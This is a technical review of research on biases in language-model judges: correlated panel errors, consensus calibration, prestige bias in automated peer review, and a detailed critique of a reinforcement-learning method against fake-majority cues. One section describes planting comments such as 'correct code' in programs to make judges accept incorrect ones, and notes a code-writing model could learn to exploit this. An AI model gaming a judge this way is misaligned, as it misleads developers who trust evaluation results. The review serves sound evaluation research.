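With a correlation of 0.7, eleven judges are barely better than one. In the two-source model, their majority would have a weight of 0.42, compared with 0.41 for a single judge. A lopsided vote also loses most of its value as evidence. A nine-to-two vote is even less reliable than the average vote, because judges that nearly always agree tend to split only on hard questions.

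Adding judges doesn't solve the problem of correlated errors. A large enough panel would almost always be right if its judges' errors were independent. With a correlation of 1/6, eleven judges reach 66.2% accuracy, and no number of judges can exceed 68.75%. On the other 31.25% of questions, $q$ is below one half, so adding judges makes the panel more likely to choose the wrong answer.

The correlations that Yang and colleagues measured are high. They asked the same model several times and took a majority vote. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. (Independent voting would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%, because a majority magnifies errors when the average judge is wrong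 more often than right.)

The beta-binomial formula predicted the accuracy of these panels with a typical error of less than 1 percentage point, while assuming independence gave errors of 8 to 9 points. However, the researchers estimated the correlation from the same votes. Panels of different models also did worse than independence would predict, so mixing model families is not enough to make errors independent, at least when all the judges receive the same prompt. A false majority in that prompt is another reason for them to be wrong on the same questions, but the study did not test this.

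Debate changed accuracy more than voting did. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on LLMBar rose 24 points to 89.7% when it debated with GLM-5.1, but GLM-5.1 alone scores 90.0%, so the developer could have used the stronger judge by itself. Yang and colleagues warn that their software recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for A and did not count these cases. Part of the gain may therefore come from later rounds replacing unreadable verdicts.

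### Pulling judges towards a consensus

Some methods treat the panel's consensus as the target and correct each judge towards it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, do this to reduce judges' preference for their own writing. Ten models answered the same questions and also judged each other's answers. Each judge's verdicts produced Elo ratings, the system chess uses to rank players. After each comparison between models $i$ and $j$, the rating of $i$ changes by

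$$K\,(r_{ij} - \hat{p}_{ij}),$$

where $r_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ won and 0 if it lost, $\hat{p}_{ij}$ is the chance of winning that the current ratings imply, and $K$ controls the size of the change. UDA uses a small neural network to choose $K$ for each comparison and to replace the 0 or 1 with a value in between. The network's input includes the judge's own answer to the question, which helps it detect when the judge prefers an answer because it resembles its own. Training pulls each judge's ratings towards the average of all the judges' original ratings, without any human labels.

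On 100 new questions, UDA reduced the spread between the judges' ratings by 63% and raised their average correlation with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. However, simply averaging the original ratings gave a correlation of 0.89. A developer who can run all ten judges would therefore do better to average their original ratings, and UDA seems more useful for correcting a judge used alone. Each correlation covers only ten models, so these figures are not very precise.

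Zhang and colleagues warn that their method may reinforce a bias that most of the judges share. Their own simplified model shows why. Let $\epsilon_k$ be the amount by which judge $k$ overrates some model, and let $\bar{\epsilon}$ be the panel's average error. The correction moves each error part of the way towards the average:

$$\epsilon'_k = \lambda\,\epsilon_k + (1-\lambda)\,\bar{\epsilon}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

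They prove that the sum of the absolute errors can't increase. If three judges are off by +60, −60 and 0 points, the average error is 0, and moving each score halfway to the panel's average leaves errors of +30, −30 and 0. But if they are off by +60, +60 and 0, the average error is +40, and the new errors are +50, +50 and +20. The total is still 120 and the one accurate judge has become less accurate, yet the judges agree more. The average error never changes, so this correction can't remove a bias that the whole panel shares.

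A further experiment shows that judges can agree more while becoming less accurate. Without the information about each judge's own answer, the network reduced the spread by 66%, slightly more than the full method, but the correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51. Zhang and colleagues call this a "false consensus". They did not test majority claims or citations. But nearly all the judges in the October 2026 retest marked down answers with fake citations, and pulling them towards their consensus would preserve that penalty whether or not it is justified.

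### Comments in program code

Judges also see claims about quality and authorship in the work itself. Programs, for example, can contain comments, which are notes for human readers that computers ignore. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such comments affect judges that decide if a program is correct. They took 200 programming tasks in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution per task. They removed all comments from the solutions, then added one line at the top of each.

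One version of this line was simply "correct code". Another attributed the code to an expert, using one of ten templates such as "Authored by a skilled programmer, this snippet ensures the right outcome every time." A third, called reverse authority, attributed the code to a beginner and warned of mistakes. The table shows how many percentage points each comment added to or subtracted from the share of programs the judge called correct, averaged here over the five languages and over correct and incorrect programs.

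| Judge | "Correct code" | Expert | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +9 | +2 | −6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +10 | +1 | −10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +9 | +1 | −4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +17 | −1 | −9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +25 | −2 | −1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +29 | +1 | −4 |

"Correct code" had a much larger effect than an expert's guarantee, even though the expert templates also include a promise that the code works. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B approved slightly fewer programs with the expert comments. A possible reason is that the expert comments read like advertising, while "correct code" resembles a label from someone who has already checked the program. The beginner comments had a clearer effect in most models, but they combine low status with an explicit warning, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

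Overall accuracy hides much of the effect. The comment "correct code" led GPT-4o to accept 11 more of every 100 incorrect programs, but lowered its accuracy by only about 2 points because the judge also accepted more of the correct ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the comment raised accuracy by 4 points, since without it this judge rejected about four in five correct programs.

CodeLlama 34B, a model specialised in code, was no more resistant to misleading comments. When programs in the Python tasks carried the comment "correct code", it judged all the correct ones and 98% of the incorrect ones to be correct. A comment saying the programmer was a beginner cut its accuracy on correct programs from 88% to 46%.

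Moon and colleagues also had Gemini write test cases and work through them before judging the Python programs. A "correct code" comment at the top of the program then lowered its accuracy on incorrect programs by 7 points instead of 12. But its accuracy without any comment dropped from 72% to 67% over all programs. Gemini only reasoned about what the code would do, whereas running the tests would give results that a comment can't influence.

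### Names and institutions in peer review

Authors' names and institutions can influence human reviewers of scientific papers. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, cite a randomised trial at an economics journal in which hiding the authors' identities lowered acceptance rates for authors from top institutions. They tested whether a language model behaves similarly. GPT-4o-mini acted as editor and reviewer for ten papers from the journal *PNAS*, each with 40 invented author names. Every paper appeared under Harvard, Stanford and two less prestigious public universities in the same states, so the institution gave no information about the paper's quality. The researchers ran each combination 50 times, with five separate prompts for scores, comments and decisions, which produced 402,500 responses.

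Papers from the less prestigious universities received lower quality scores in all three scientific fields, and at the editor stage this result remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The effects on rejections were smaller, and most were not significant after the correction. One exception was that women at less prestigious universities received more recommendations to reject, relative to men, than women at prestigious ones did. Showing any author's identity lowered the rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of its average level.

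The large number of responses makes these estimates precise for the ten papers, but not for papers in general. All ten were good enough for *PNAS*, so the experiment can't show whether a famous university would save a poor paper from rejection. Howell and colleagues describe two other studies that found a preference for elite institutions, an experiment with over 1,000 economics papers and an audit of nine models on machine learning papers. In the audit, some biases that were barely visible in the ratings appeared in the models' probabilities, as with the typed decision models in the retest. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites further simulations that favoured senior and prominent authors.

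Hiding the names may not be enough to stop a language model from identifying a paper's authors. GPT-4o-mini identified who wrote six of the ten papers from the text alone, probably because earlier versions or press coverage were in its training data. The researchers had to change the titles and abstracts before it stopped recognising the papers.

### How close these tests are to real use

Peer review is the most realistic of these settings, since real manuscripts list affiliations unless the journal removes them. But language models mostly assist human reviewers. Howell and colleagues cite a trial at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, in which a model commented on human reviews and 27% of the reviewers revised theirs. A model's preference for Harvard would affect a decision only through such advice, and nobody in these studies measured how large that effect is.

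The code benchmark uses real submissions to programming contests, but people rarely write the comment "correct code". The comment could become common if developers trained a code-writing model against a judge that rewards it. Many development teams can also run tests, so the judge's verdict matters less.

The panel experiments are further from practice. Ma and colleagues deliberately kept their systems simple, and they still represented the majority with an invented sentence about unnamed people, whereas a real meta-judge sees how the panel's members voted. None of these studies gave a meta-judge the same judgments with different vote counts, which would show whether it follows the majority or the better argument. Most of the models tested are from 2025 or earlier.

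## Reinforcement learning on conflict data

Training a judge model on fake majorities that are right half the time makes it more accurate and harder to sway, but a fake majority still affects its verdicts. Wang and colleagues tested their version of this method, Epistemic Independence Training (EIT), on Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters, using subjects absent from training. Before EIT, the model scored 13.7 points higher when the fake majority was right than when it was wrong. After EIT, the difference was 8.6 points.

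A later version of the paper, *Treat Bias as Noise*, appeared at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. Its title refers to reasoning instead of judges, which better suits experiments with exam questions. This version describes the goal as teaching a model that cues are unreliable, so that it neither follows nor rejects them. It lists verbosity instead of position among the cues that were new to the model. The main claims are otherwise the same, and the figures below come from the preprint.

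### From exam question to model update

The questions come from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions with up to ten options each. EIT uses them as follows:

1. The researchers keep the correct option and one wrong option.
2. They add a claimed majority after the options, using one of their 24 templates. It backs the correct option in half of the examples and the wrong option in the other half.
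3. The model writes eight responses to the prompt. Each contains reasoning and an answer, and can be up to 1,024 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).
4. A reward function scores each response.
5. GRPO makes the responses that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable.

The published update for one prompt $x$ is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big(R(y_i)-\bar{R}_G\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) \;-\; \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

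where $G = 8$ is the number of responses, $R(y_i)$ is the reward of response $y_i$, and $\bar{R}_G$ is the group's average. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the direction in which to change the model's parameters $\theta$ to make that response more probable. The last term penalizes the model for drifting away from its original version. Its coefficient, $\beta = 0.0005$, is so small that the rewards do nearly all the steering.

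Wang and colleagues trained on 4,637 questions in maths, physics, law and chemistry, and validated on another 246 from the same subjects. The test set has 432 questions in biology, computer science, economics and health. They stopped training when the reward levelled off, after about 110 updates for Qwen3-4B and 70 for Qwen3-1.7B. If each batch held 128 questions, that is about three passes through the data for the larger model and two for the smaller.

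The experiments compared EIT with the untrained models, SFT on the same questions, and prompts with added instructions, for example to evaluate information independently of any reported consensus.

### What each verdict earns

The reward has three parts. A response earns 0.1 for following the required format of reasoning before answering, and 1.0 for a correct answer. The third part, the independence reward, depends on the cue. When the cue backs the wrong answer, a correct verdict earns another 0.5 and following the cue costs 0.5. When the cue backs the correct answer, a wrong verdict costs 0.3 and a correct one earns nothing extra. Without the format reward, the totals are:

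| | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue backs the wrong answer | +1.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| Cue backs the correct answer | +1.0 | −0.3 | 1.3 |

If six of eight responses are correct on a prompt with a wrong cue, the average reward is 1.0, so each correct response counts as +0.5 and each wrong one as −1.5. With a right cue and the same split, the average is 0.675, so each correct response counts as +0.325 and each wrong one as −0.975. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of GRPO.

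Wang and colleagues give no bonus for agreeing with a correct cue because they worry that it would teach the model to always follow the cue. They penalize following a wrong cue more than opposing a correct one because they consider the first error more important. These choices affect which policy earns the most reward, as calculated below.

### Results with fake majorities

The next table shows the test results as percentages, with the cue effect in percentage points.

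| Model | Clean accuracy | Right-cue accuracy | Wrong-cue accuracy | Cue effect | Robustness, right cue | Robustness, wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3-1.7B* | | | | | | |
| Untrained | 84.3 | 81.4 | 68.3 | 13.1 | 92.5 | 58.0 |
| Instructions | 82.4 | 83.6 | 75.4 | 8.2 | 82.8 | 75.4 |
| SFT | 52.1 | 55.5 | 59.8 | −4.3 | 30.5 | 33.0 |
| EIT | 85.1 | 85.2 | 78.4 | 6.8 | 91.1 | 76.2 |
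| *Qwen3-4B* | | | | | | |
| Untrained | 77.0 | 83.8 | 70.1 | 13.7 | 90.4 | 63.6 |
| Instructions | 75.4 | 73.4 | 64.9 | 8.5 | 69.5 | 61.4 |
| SFT | 82.0 | 85.2 | 80.5 | 4.7 | 80.5 | 68.8 |
| EIT | 84.4 | 91.9 | 83.3 | 8.6 | 89.7 | 80.0 |

EIT raised Qwen3-4B's wrong-cue accuracy by 13.2 points but also raised clean accuracy by 7.4, so about half of the gain may be unrelated to the cue. The cue effect fell by 5.1 points for this model and by 6.3 for Qwen3-1.7B. With 432 questions, the standard error of such a change is probably between 2 and 3 points. Together, the two drops are fairly good evidence that EIT reduces the effect on new subjects, though neither is conclusive on its own.

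For Qwen3-4B, the whole reduction comes from wrong cues. Before training, a wrong majority lowered the model's score by 6.9 points compared with the clean prompt, and after training it lowered the score by only 1.1. A correct majority raised the score by 6.8 points before training and 7.5 after, so the model still uses majorities.

SFT has the smallest cue effect for Qwen3-4B, but its figures may come from fewer than 432 questions. All 17 of its test results, including those for other cues, are whole multiples of 1/128 after rounding, which would be very unlikely with 432 questions. With 128 questions, its cue effect of 4.7 points would amount to six questions, too few to tell whether SFT has a smaller cue effect than EIT.

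The instructions reduced Qwen3-4B's cue effect as much as EIT did, but they lowered its accuracy. For Qwen3-1.7B, they came close to EIT on every measure except right-cue robustness. EIT's advantage over changing the prompt therefore depends on the model.

### The validation set points the other way

On the validation set, Qwen3-4B's cue effect did not fall. Its accuracy rose with every kind of prompt, but least with a wrong cue:

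| Qwen3-4B, validation set | Clean | Right cue | Wrong cue | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66.2 | 71.3 | 63.3 | 8.0 |
| EIT | 80.8 | 78.3 | 68.7 | 9.6 |

A wrong majority lowered the model's score by 2.9 points before training and 12.1 after. The larger drop is surprising because the validation questions come from the subjects used in training, where the method should work best. The cue effect rose from 8.0 to 9.6 points, which is well within chance for only 246 questions, but this result does not support the reduction seen on the test set. For Qwen3-1.7B, the effect fell from 7.7 to 3.9 points on the validation set, so three of the four comparisons show a decrease.

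Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B three times with different random seeds. Wrong-cue robustness on the test set was 77.9% twice and 78.7% once, slightly below the 80.0% in the main results. The average gain over the untrained model is 14.6 points, compared with 16.4 in the main results. Clean accuracy averaged 85.0%, so its gain is also stable across seeds. The paper doesn't report right-cue or wrong-cue accuracies for the three runs, so the stability of the cue effect is unknown.

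### What the robustness rate adds

Much of the rise in wrong-cue robustness, from 63.6% to 80.0%, comes from a drop in verdict changes that cancel out in accuracy, which makes it look more impressive than the fall in the cue effect. In the untrained Qwen3-4B, the wrong majority changed 36.4 of every 100 verdicts, but accuracy fell by only 6.9 points. If every verdict was one of the two options, about 21.7 went from right to wrong and 14.7 from wrong to right. After EIT, about 10.6 went from right to wrong and 9.4 from wrong to right. Of the 16.4-point gain in robustness, 5.8 points come from a smaller net move towards the majority's answer and 10.6 from fewer changes that cancel out.

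The verdicts that went from wrong to right are strange because, on a two-option question, a wrong majority supports the same answer as a model that is already wrong. The untrained model made 23 errors per 100 clean questions, and it would have dropped about 15 of those wrong answers just after a majority endorsed them. If chance caused these changes, many verdicts should also have moved away from a correct cue, but only about 1 in 100 did. Unreadable answers may be part of the explanation, since a switch from an unreadable answer to a wrong one counts as a changed verdict but leaves accuracy the same. The accuracies are therefore a safer basis for judging EIT than the robustness rates.

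### Does the best policy ignore the cue?

Wang and colleagues write that under their reward "the optimal policy must ignore b entirely", where $b$ is the answer the cue points to. Their published reward values do not support this claim. The following calculation is not in their paper.

Excluding the format reward, a judge that cannot tell which answer is correct earns 1.0 on right-cue prompts and −0.5 on wrong-cue prompts by always following the cue, an average of 0.25. Guessing at random earns 0.35 and 0.5, an average of 0.425. Always opposing the cue earns −0.3 and 1.5, an average of 0.6. Opposing the cue is therefore the best policy, although all three give the correct answer half the time.

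Now suppose the judge has read the answers and believes with probability $c$ that the cued one is correct. Since the cue is right half the time, it adds nothing to this belief. The expected rewards are

$$\text{choose the cued answer:}\quad 1.0\,c - 0.5\,(1-c) = 1.5c - 0.5,$$

$$\text{choose the other answer:}\quad -0.3\,c + 1.5\,(1-c) = 1.5 - 1.8c.$$

The first is larger only when $c > 2.0/3.3 \approx 0.606$. A judge that is 55% sure of the cued answer should therefore pick the other one, even though that lowers its accuracy.

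This follows from the last column of the reward table. With two options, the reward is a constant plus accuracy, weighted by 2.0 on prompts where the cue is wrong and 1.3 on prompts where it is right. Training on balanced data with these weights favours the same policy as rewarding accuracy on data where the cue is right $1.3/3.3 = 39.4\%$ of the time. In the earlier two-source model, such a cue has a weight of $\log(1.3/2.0) = -0.43$, which pushes the judge mildly against the cue and can only change verdicts on which the judge is less than 60.6% sure.

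The reward is easy to make even. If $\gamma_1$ is the bonus and penalty with a wrong cue and $\gamma_2$ is the penalty with a right one, the difference in reward between a correct and an incorrect answer is $1 + 2\gamma_1$ with a wrong cue and $1 + \gamma_2$ with a right one. These are equal when $\gamma_2 = 2\gamma_1$, so raising $\gamma_2$ from 0.3 to 1.0 would remove the push against the cue. Rewarding only accuracy would also remove it, because both differences would be 1.0.

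The trained models have not reached the policy that this reward favours, which is to oppose the cue on close calls. A model with that policy would have a negative cue effect, but theirs are still positive. The reward worked against their existing tendency to follow majorities, and training ended before that tendency was gone.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

The push against the cue depends on a detail of GRPO. The usual formula, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives it, divides each response's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

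$$A_i = \frac{R(y_i) - \bar{R}_G}{\sigma_G}.$$

Wang and colleagues' published equation leaves out $\sigma_G$, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example with six correct responses out of eight, $\sigma_G$ is 0.866 with a wrong cue and 0.563 with a right one. Dividing by $\sigma_G$ turns both +0.5 and +0.325 into +0.58, and both −1.5 and −0.975 into −1.73. When a group contains only two reward values, the size of their difference cancels out. Format differences and unreadable answers add other reward values, so in practice the cancellation is only approximate.

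Division also brings the threshold for choosing the cued answer down to 50%. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for large groups, the version without division raises the average success rate $p$, while the version with division raises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. Take a set of prompts that look equally convincing to the judge, and let $f$ be the probability that it picks the cued answer on them. If the cue is right on a share $c$ of these prompts, the quantity to maximize is

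$$c \cdot 2\arcsin\sqrt{f} + (1-c)\cdot 2\arcsin\sqrt{1-f} = (2c-1)\cdot 2\arcsin\sqrt{f} + \text{constant}.$$

This increases with $f$ exactly when $c$ exceeds one half. So with division, the best policy for two-option questions would ignore a balanced cue, as Wang and colleagues intended. As a side effect, division gives prompts the model almost always or almost never gets right more influence on training than prompts of medium difficulty.

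### What the ablations show

An ablation removes one component of a method to find out how much it contributes. Wang and colleagues ran two with Qwen3-4B, one on the data and one on the reward.

To test whether the even split of right and wrong cues matters, they trained a model on wrong cues only. Its wrong-cue robustness rose from 63.6% to 84.2%, a larger gain than with EIT, but its right-cue robustness fell from 90.4% to 71.2%. The average of the two rose only from 77.0% to 77.7%, compared with 84.9% for EIT. Training on wrong cues seems to have taught the model to resist majorities whether or not they were right. This is the best evidence in the paper for the even split.

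Training on wrong cues also stopped well short of the best policy. The model would have earned a perfect training score by opposing every majority, but it did not learn to do this. If it had, its right-cue robustness would have been close to its error rate on clean prompts, probably around 20%.

The reward ablation is harder to reconcile with the paper's explanation, whose core principle is that a cue loses its influence once it no longer predicts reward. On conflict data, the cue already fails to predict a reward for accuracy, because following it earns no more than guessing. If the principle were enough, training on accuracy alone should have made the model more robust to wrong cues, but Wang and colleagues call the results indistinguishable from the baseline. Without the independence reward, wrong-cue robustness was 65.8%, barely above the untrained model's 63.6%.

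One possible explanation is that the incentive to oppose the cue causes much of the effect. A model with a strong habit of following majorities may need that incentive to lose the habit within 110 updates. Another is that the independence reward makes the updates larger. On wrong-cue prompts, it raises the difference in reward between a correct and an incorrect verdict from 1.0 to 2.0, and a deferential model makes most of its mistakes on these prompts.

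The paper does not test $\gamma_1 = 0.5$ with $\gamma_2 = 1.0$, which would help separate the two possible causes. The difference would then be 2.0 with either cue, so there would be no push. The size of the reward would be the more likely cause if wrong-cue robustness stayed near 80%, and the push would be more likely if it fell back towards 66%.

Both explanations require training without division by the standard deviation. With division, the independence reward would hardly change the updates on two-option questions, so removing the reward should make little difference. The large drop in the ablation therefore suggests that the training code follows the published equation, which omits this division. If the code does divide, the drop must come from chance or from responses without a readable answer.

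Another, simpler possibility is that the accuracy-only run hardly learned anything, perhaps because its updates were too small. Reinforcement learning for accuracy normally makes a model more accurate on similar questions, but this run apparently did not. If it hardly learned, it is weak evidence about whether balanced data is enough to remove a bias. The ablation still shows that the independence reward helped in this setup, but it does not support the claim that the reward worked by making the model treat the cue as noise.

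### Comparison with larger models

Wang and colleagues also tested whether larger models would resist majorities without special training. When the majority was wrong, the untrained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B scored 72.5% and 75.2%, while Qwen3-4B scored 83.3% after EIT. They conclude that targeted training is more effective than increasing model size.

In this model family and at these sizes, doubling the size raised accuracy slightly but did not improve resistance to a wrong majority. Qwen3-8B scored 79.6% on clean prompts, and a wrong majority lowered its accuracy by 7.1 points, about the same as the 6.9-point drop for the untrained Qwen3-4B. But 14 billion parameters is small by current standards, and the result may not extend to the strongest models. In Lukassen and colleagues' retest, a claimed majority moved GPT-6.1 Sol's verdicts by only one point, although that test used preference pairs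 and a single sentence.

EIT also helped the larger model less. After training, Qwen3-8B scored 82.6% on clean prompts and 77.4% with a wrong majority, a loss of 5.2 points. Qwen3-4B scored higher on both after the same training. Nothing in the method explains why the model with twice as many parameters did worse.

### Comparison with GroupDRO and IRM

The two older methods for ignoring spurious cues, GroupDRO and IRM, perform nearly as well as EIT. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B on the test set.

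| Method | Clean accuracy | Wrong-cue accuracy | Loss from the wrong cue | Robustness, wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 77.0 | 70.1 | 6.9 | 63.6 |
| GroupDRO | 81.9 | 78.6 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
| IRM | 82.3 | 80.3 | 2.0 | 76.2 |
| EIT | 84.4 | 83.3 | 1.1 | 80.0 |

EIT leads on every measure, but its lead over IRM is small. Their losses from the wrong cue differ by less than one point. EIT's robustness is 3.8 points higher in the main results and 2.0 points higher when averaged over the three seeds. Chance could explain a gap of that size on 432 questions.

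GroupDRO might also have done better if Wang and colleagues had put right-cue and wrong-cue prompts in separate groups. The comparison omits right-cue accuracies, so readers can't calculate the cue effect or check whether either method reduces the loss by teaching the model to oppose majorities.

### Do finished answers explain part of the gain?

The untrained models' scores make it unclear what EIT improves. On clean test prompts, Qwen3-1.7B scored 84.3%, Qwen3-8B 79.6% and Qwen3-4B 77.0%. A model would not normally beat one more than twice its size from the same family on exam questions.

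A limit on response length could produce such a result. In training, the models could write at most 1,024 tokens per response. If the same limit applied in the tests, a model that reasons at length would sometimes be cut off before answering and marked wrong. Training could then raise accuracy just by teaching the model to finish within the limit. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of how researchers measure self-improvement in language models, warns that such cut-offs severely distort the results if their rate changes during training, but are harmless if it stays constant.

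Unreadable answers seem to have entered Wang and colleagues' figures. With the debiasing instructions, Qwen3-4B scored only 40.9% on clean validation prompts, which contained no cue that could have misled it, although guessing would give 50%. If its readable answers were right at least half the time, at least 18% of its responses had no readable answer.

The other result is the collapse of Qwen3-1.7B after SFT. The model kept only 31 to 33% of its verdicts when a cue appeared, whereas a judge that flipped a coin every time would keep half. Missing answers would explain this. Suppose 35% of its responses, at random, were unreadable and 80% of the rest were correct. The model would then score 52% on clean prompts, which is its actual score. If every unreadable response counted as a changed verdict, it would keep about 29% of its verdicts. Much of the apparent failure of SFT on the small model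 could therefore come from missing answers.

Other papers report how often responses are cut off. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), 9.6% of responses were incomplete with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and 3.2% with 5,120. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of responses hit a limit of 3,072 tokens at the start of reinforcement learning, and the share fell quickly during training. *GlyphBench* (2026) reports cut-offs even with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, though their share fell from 22.6% to 6.5%. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a run with a short limit in which accuracy first rose because fewer responses were cut off. The accuracy of completed responses began to improve only after step 100, near the point where Wang and colleagues stopped training Qwen3-4B.

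A truncation rate of this size would be enough to explain EIT's gain in clean accuracy. If Qwen3-4B's completed answers were 84.4% correct both before and after training, cutting off 8.8% of the untrained model's responses would account for its 77.0% accuracy. The same calculation gives 18% on the validation set, which is plausible because maths and physics questions tend to need longer calculations.

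But several findings count against this simple explanation. If cut-offs had held back the larger models and training had removed them, the larger models should have come out ahead. After EIT, the smaller models still scored higher, with Qwen3-1.7B at 85.1%, Qwen3-4B at 84.4% and Qwen3-8B at 82.6%. Unreadable answers can also be more common in smaller models. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the scoring software failed to find an answer in 12.4% of the smallest model's responses to MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and in 5.4% of the largest model's. A reward for accuracy alone should also teach a model to finish its answers, but in the ablation it brought no visible improvement.

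Cut-offs are a poor explanation for the smaller cue effect. If they are equally common with right and wrong cues, they lower both accuracies by the same proportion, which shrinks the measured cue effect. Removing them would then have raised Qwen3-4B's cue effect from 13.7 to about 15.0 points, but it fell to 8.6. Cut-offs could explain the drop if wrong cues made the untrained model write longer responses. This is possible, because in several published traces the model starts to doubt itself and reconsider when it gets to the majority or the expert.

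Learning to finish within the limit is an improvement for a judge that has to be cheap to run. *MR. Judge* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to train judges of images and text, found that endless or repetitive reasoning held back training progress. Giving no reward to responses over a maximum length helped, and a maximum of 1,024 tokens worked best. But this skill has nothing to do with majorities, and a developer could get some of the same benefit by allowing longer responses. Retesting the untrained and trained models with a limit of several thousand tokens, and reporting how many responses contain no answer, would show how much of EIT's accuracy gain remains.

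## How far training on fake majorities carries over

EIT trains a judge only on fake majorities, so its value depends partly on whether the resistance extends to cues and tasks absent from training. The evidence is good for Qwen3-1.7B, the smaller of the two main models, which fake experts swayed far less after training. Fake experts swayed Qwen3-4B no less than before. The paper's largest gain, 39.1 points in robustness to irrelevant remarks, is measured against a doubtful baseline.

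The method doesn't guarantee that training on one kind of cue carries over to another. In the two-source model, each kind of cue has its own weight, $\log\frac{r}{1-r}$. Training on balanced data moves $r$ to one half only for majority claims, because examples with fake majorities contain no information about how often experts are right. Training could still carry over if the model treats both cues alike, for instance by tending to prefer whichever option somebody endorses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the cue they inject, but they conclude from their tests that the model learns a general independence and not a habit tied to one cue.

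### Fake experts

The table shows accuracy with expert claims before and after EIT, in per cent, and the cue effect in percentage points. The test questions come from new subjects and the validation questions from the subjects used in training.

| Model and questions | Right claim | Wrong claim | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, test | 85.2 → 84.2 | 70.4 → 80.5 | 14.8 → 3.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, validation | 69.9 → 74.7 | 61.3 → 74.8 | 8.6 → −0.1 |
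| Qwen3-4B, test | 82.5 → 87.9 | 73.1 → 75.6 | 9.4 → 12.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, validation | 69.5 → 89.4 | 60.5 → 74.0 | 9.0 → 15.4 |

The cue effect fell on both sets of questions for the smaller model and rose on both for the larger one. Whether these changes exceed chance depends on the number of questions. The cue effect is $f - o$, where $f$ and $o$ are the shares of questions on which the verdict follows or opposes the cue both times. Its standard error on $N$ questions is

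$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{f + o - (f-o)^2}{N}}.$$

The paper doesn't report $f + o$, but its robustness rates put bounds on it. A right expert claim changed 12.1% of the untrained Qwen3-4B's verdicts, and a wrong one changed 31.5%. If every verdict was one of the two options, $f + o$ lies between the difference of these figures, 19.4%, and their sum, 43.6%. With 432 questions, this range gives a standard error of 2 to 3 percentage points for one cue effect, and about 3 points for the change in that effect between two models that answer the same questions.

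The rise of 2.9 points for Qwen3-4B is therefore no evidence that training made the model more deferential to experts. If cut-off answers lowered the untrained model's scores, a possibility discussed in the previous section, the true rise is nearer 2 points. The rise of 6.4 points on the validation set isn't conclusive either, because the set has only 246 questions and a standard error of about 4 points. But both estimates are rises, so a large reduction for this model is unlikely. For Qwen3-1.7B, the falls of 11.1 and 8.7 points are large and consistent enough that chance is an unlikely explanation.

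Wang and colleagues base their claim of transfer for Qwen3-4B on a different figure, its wrong-cue robustness with expert claims, which rose from 68.5% to 72.9%. The accuracies show that the whole gain came from fewer verdicts changing from wrong to right when an expert endorsed the wrong option. Those changes fell from about 13.8 to 9.2 per 100 verdicts, while changes from right to wrong stayed about as common, at 17.7 before training and 18.0 after. Robustness to right claims also fell, from 87.9% to 84.2%, so the average over both kinds of claim rose by less than half a point.

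For Qwen3-1.7B, the robustness rates are consistent with the accuracies, rising from 63.9% to 77.7% with wrong claims and from 85.2% to 90.7% with right ones. The contrast with Qwen3-4B may be partly because the smaller model had more to unlearn. Before training, a wrong expert lowered its accuracy by 13.9 points, compared with 3.9 for Qwen3-4B.

Other methods did no better on the larger model. For expert claims, the cue effect was 11.7 points after SFT and 15.6 points with the debiasing instructions. Qwen3-4B trained with EIT still scores higher when the expert is wrong than the untrained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B do, but these scores depend on skill at the questions as well as resistance to the expert.

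The robustness rates on the validation set need more caution than the accuracies. The two untrained models have identical rates with expert claims, 84.9% when the claim is right and 55.3% when it is wrong, although their accuracies differ. A match on both figures looks more like a copying error than a coincidence.

### Three training runs

In three runs of Qwen3-4B with different random seeds, wrong-cue robustness with expert claims was 75.4%, 72.2% and 73.6%, for a mean of 73.7%. Wang and colleagues compute a 95% interval of 69.7% to 77.7% for the mean, and they call the improvement statistically significant because the untrained model's 68.5% is below that interval.

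This interval covers only the differences between training runs. It leaves out the uncertainty in the 68.5% figure, which has a standard error of about 2.2 points from the choice of 432 questions alone. If we include the uncertainty from the choice of questions, the average gain of 5.2 points is probably around two standard errors, so a small gain in wrong-cue robustness is likely but not certain.

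For irrelevant remarks, the trained model scored 81.2%, 82.0% and 83.2% in the three runs, all above the 79.7% in the main results, so its score is stable. The doubts about the 39.1-point gain, discussed below, concern the untrained model's score, which is the same for all three runs.

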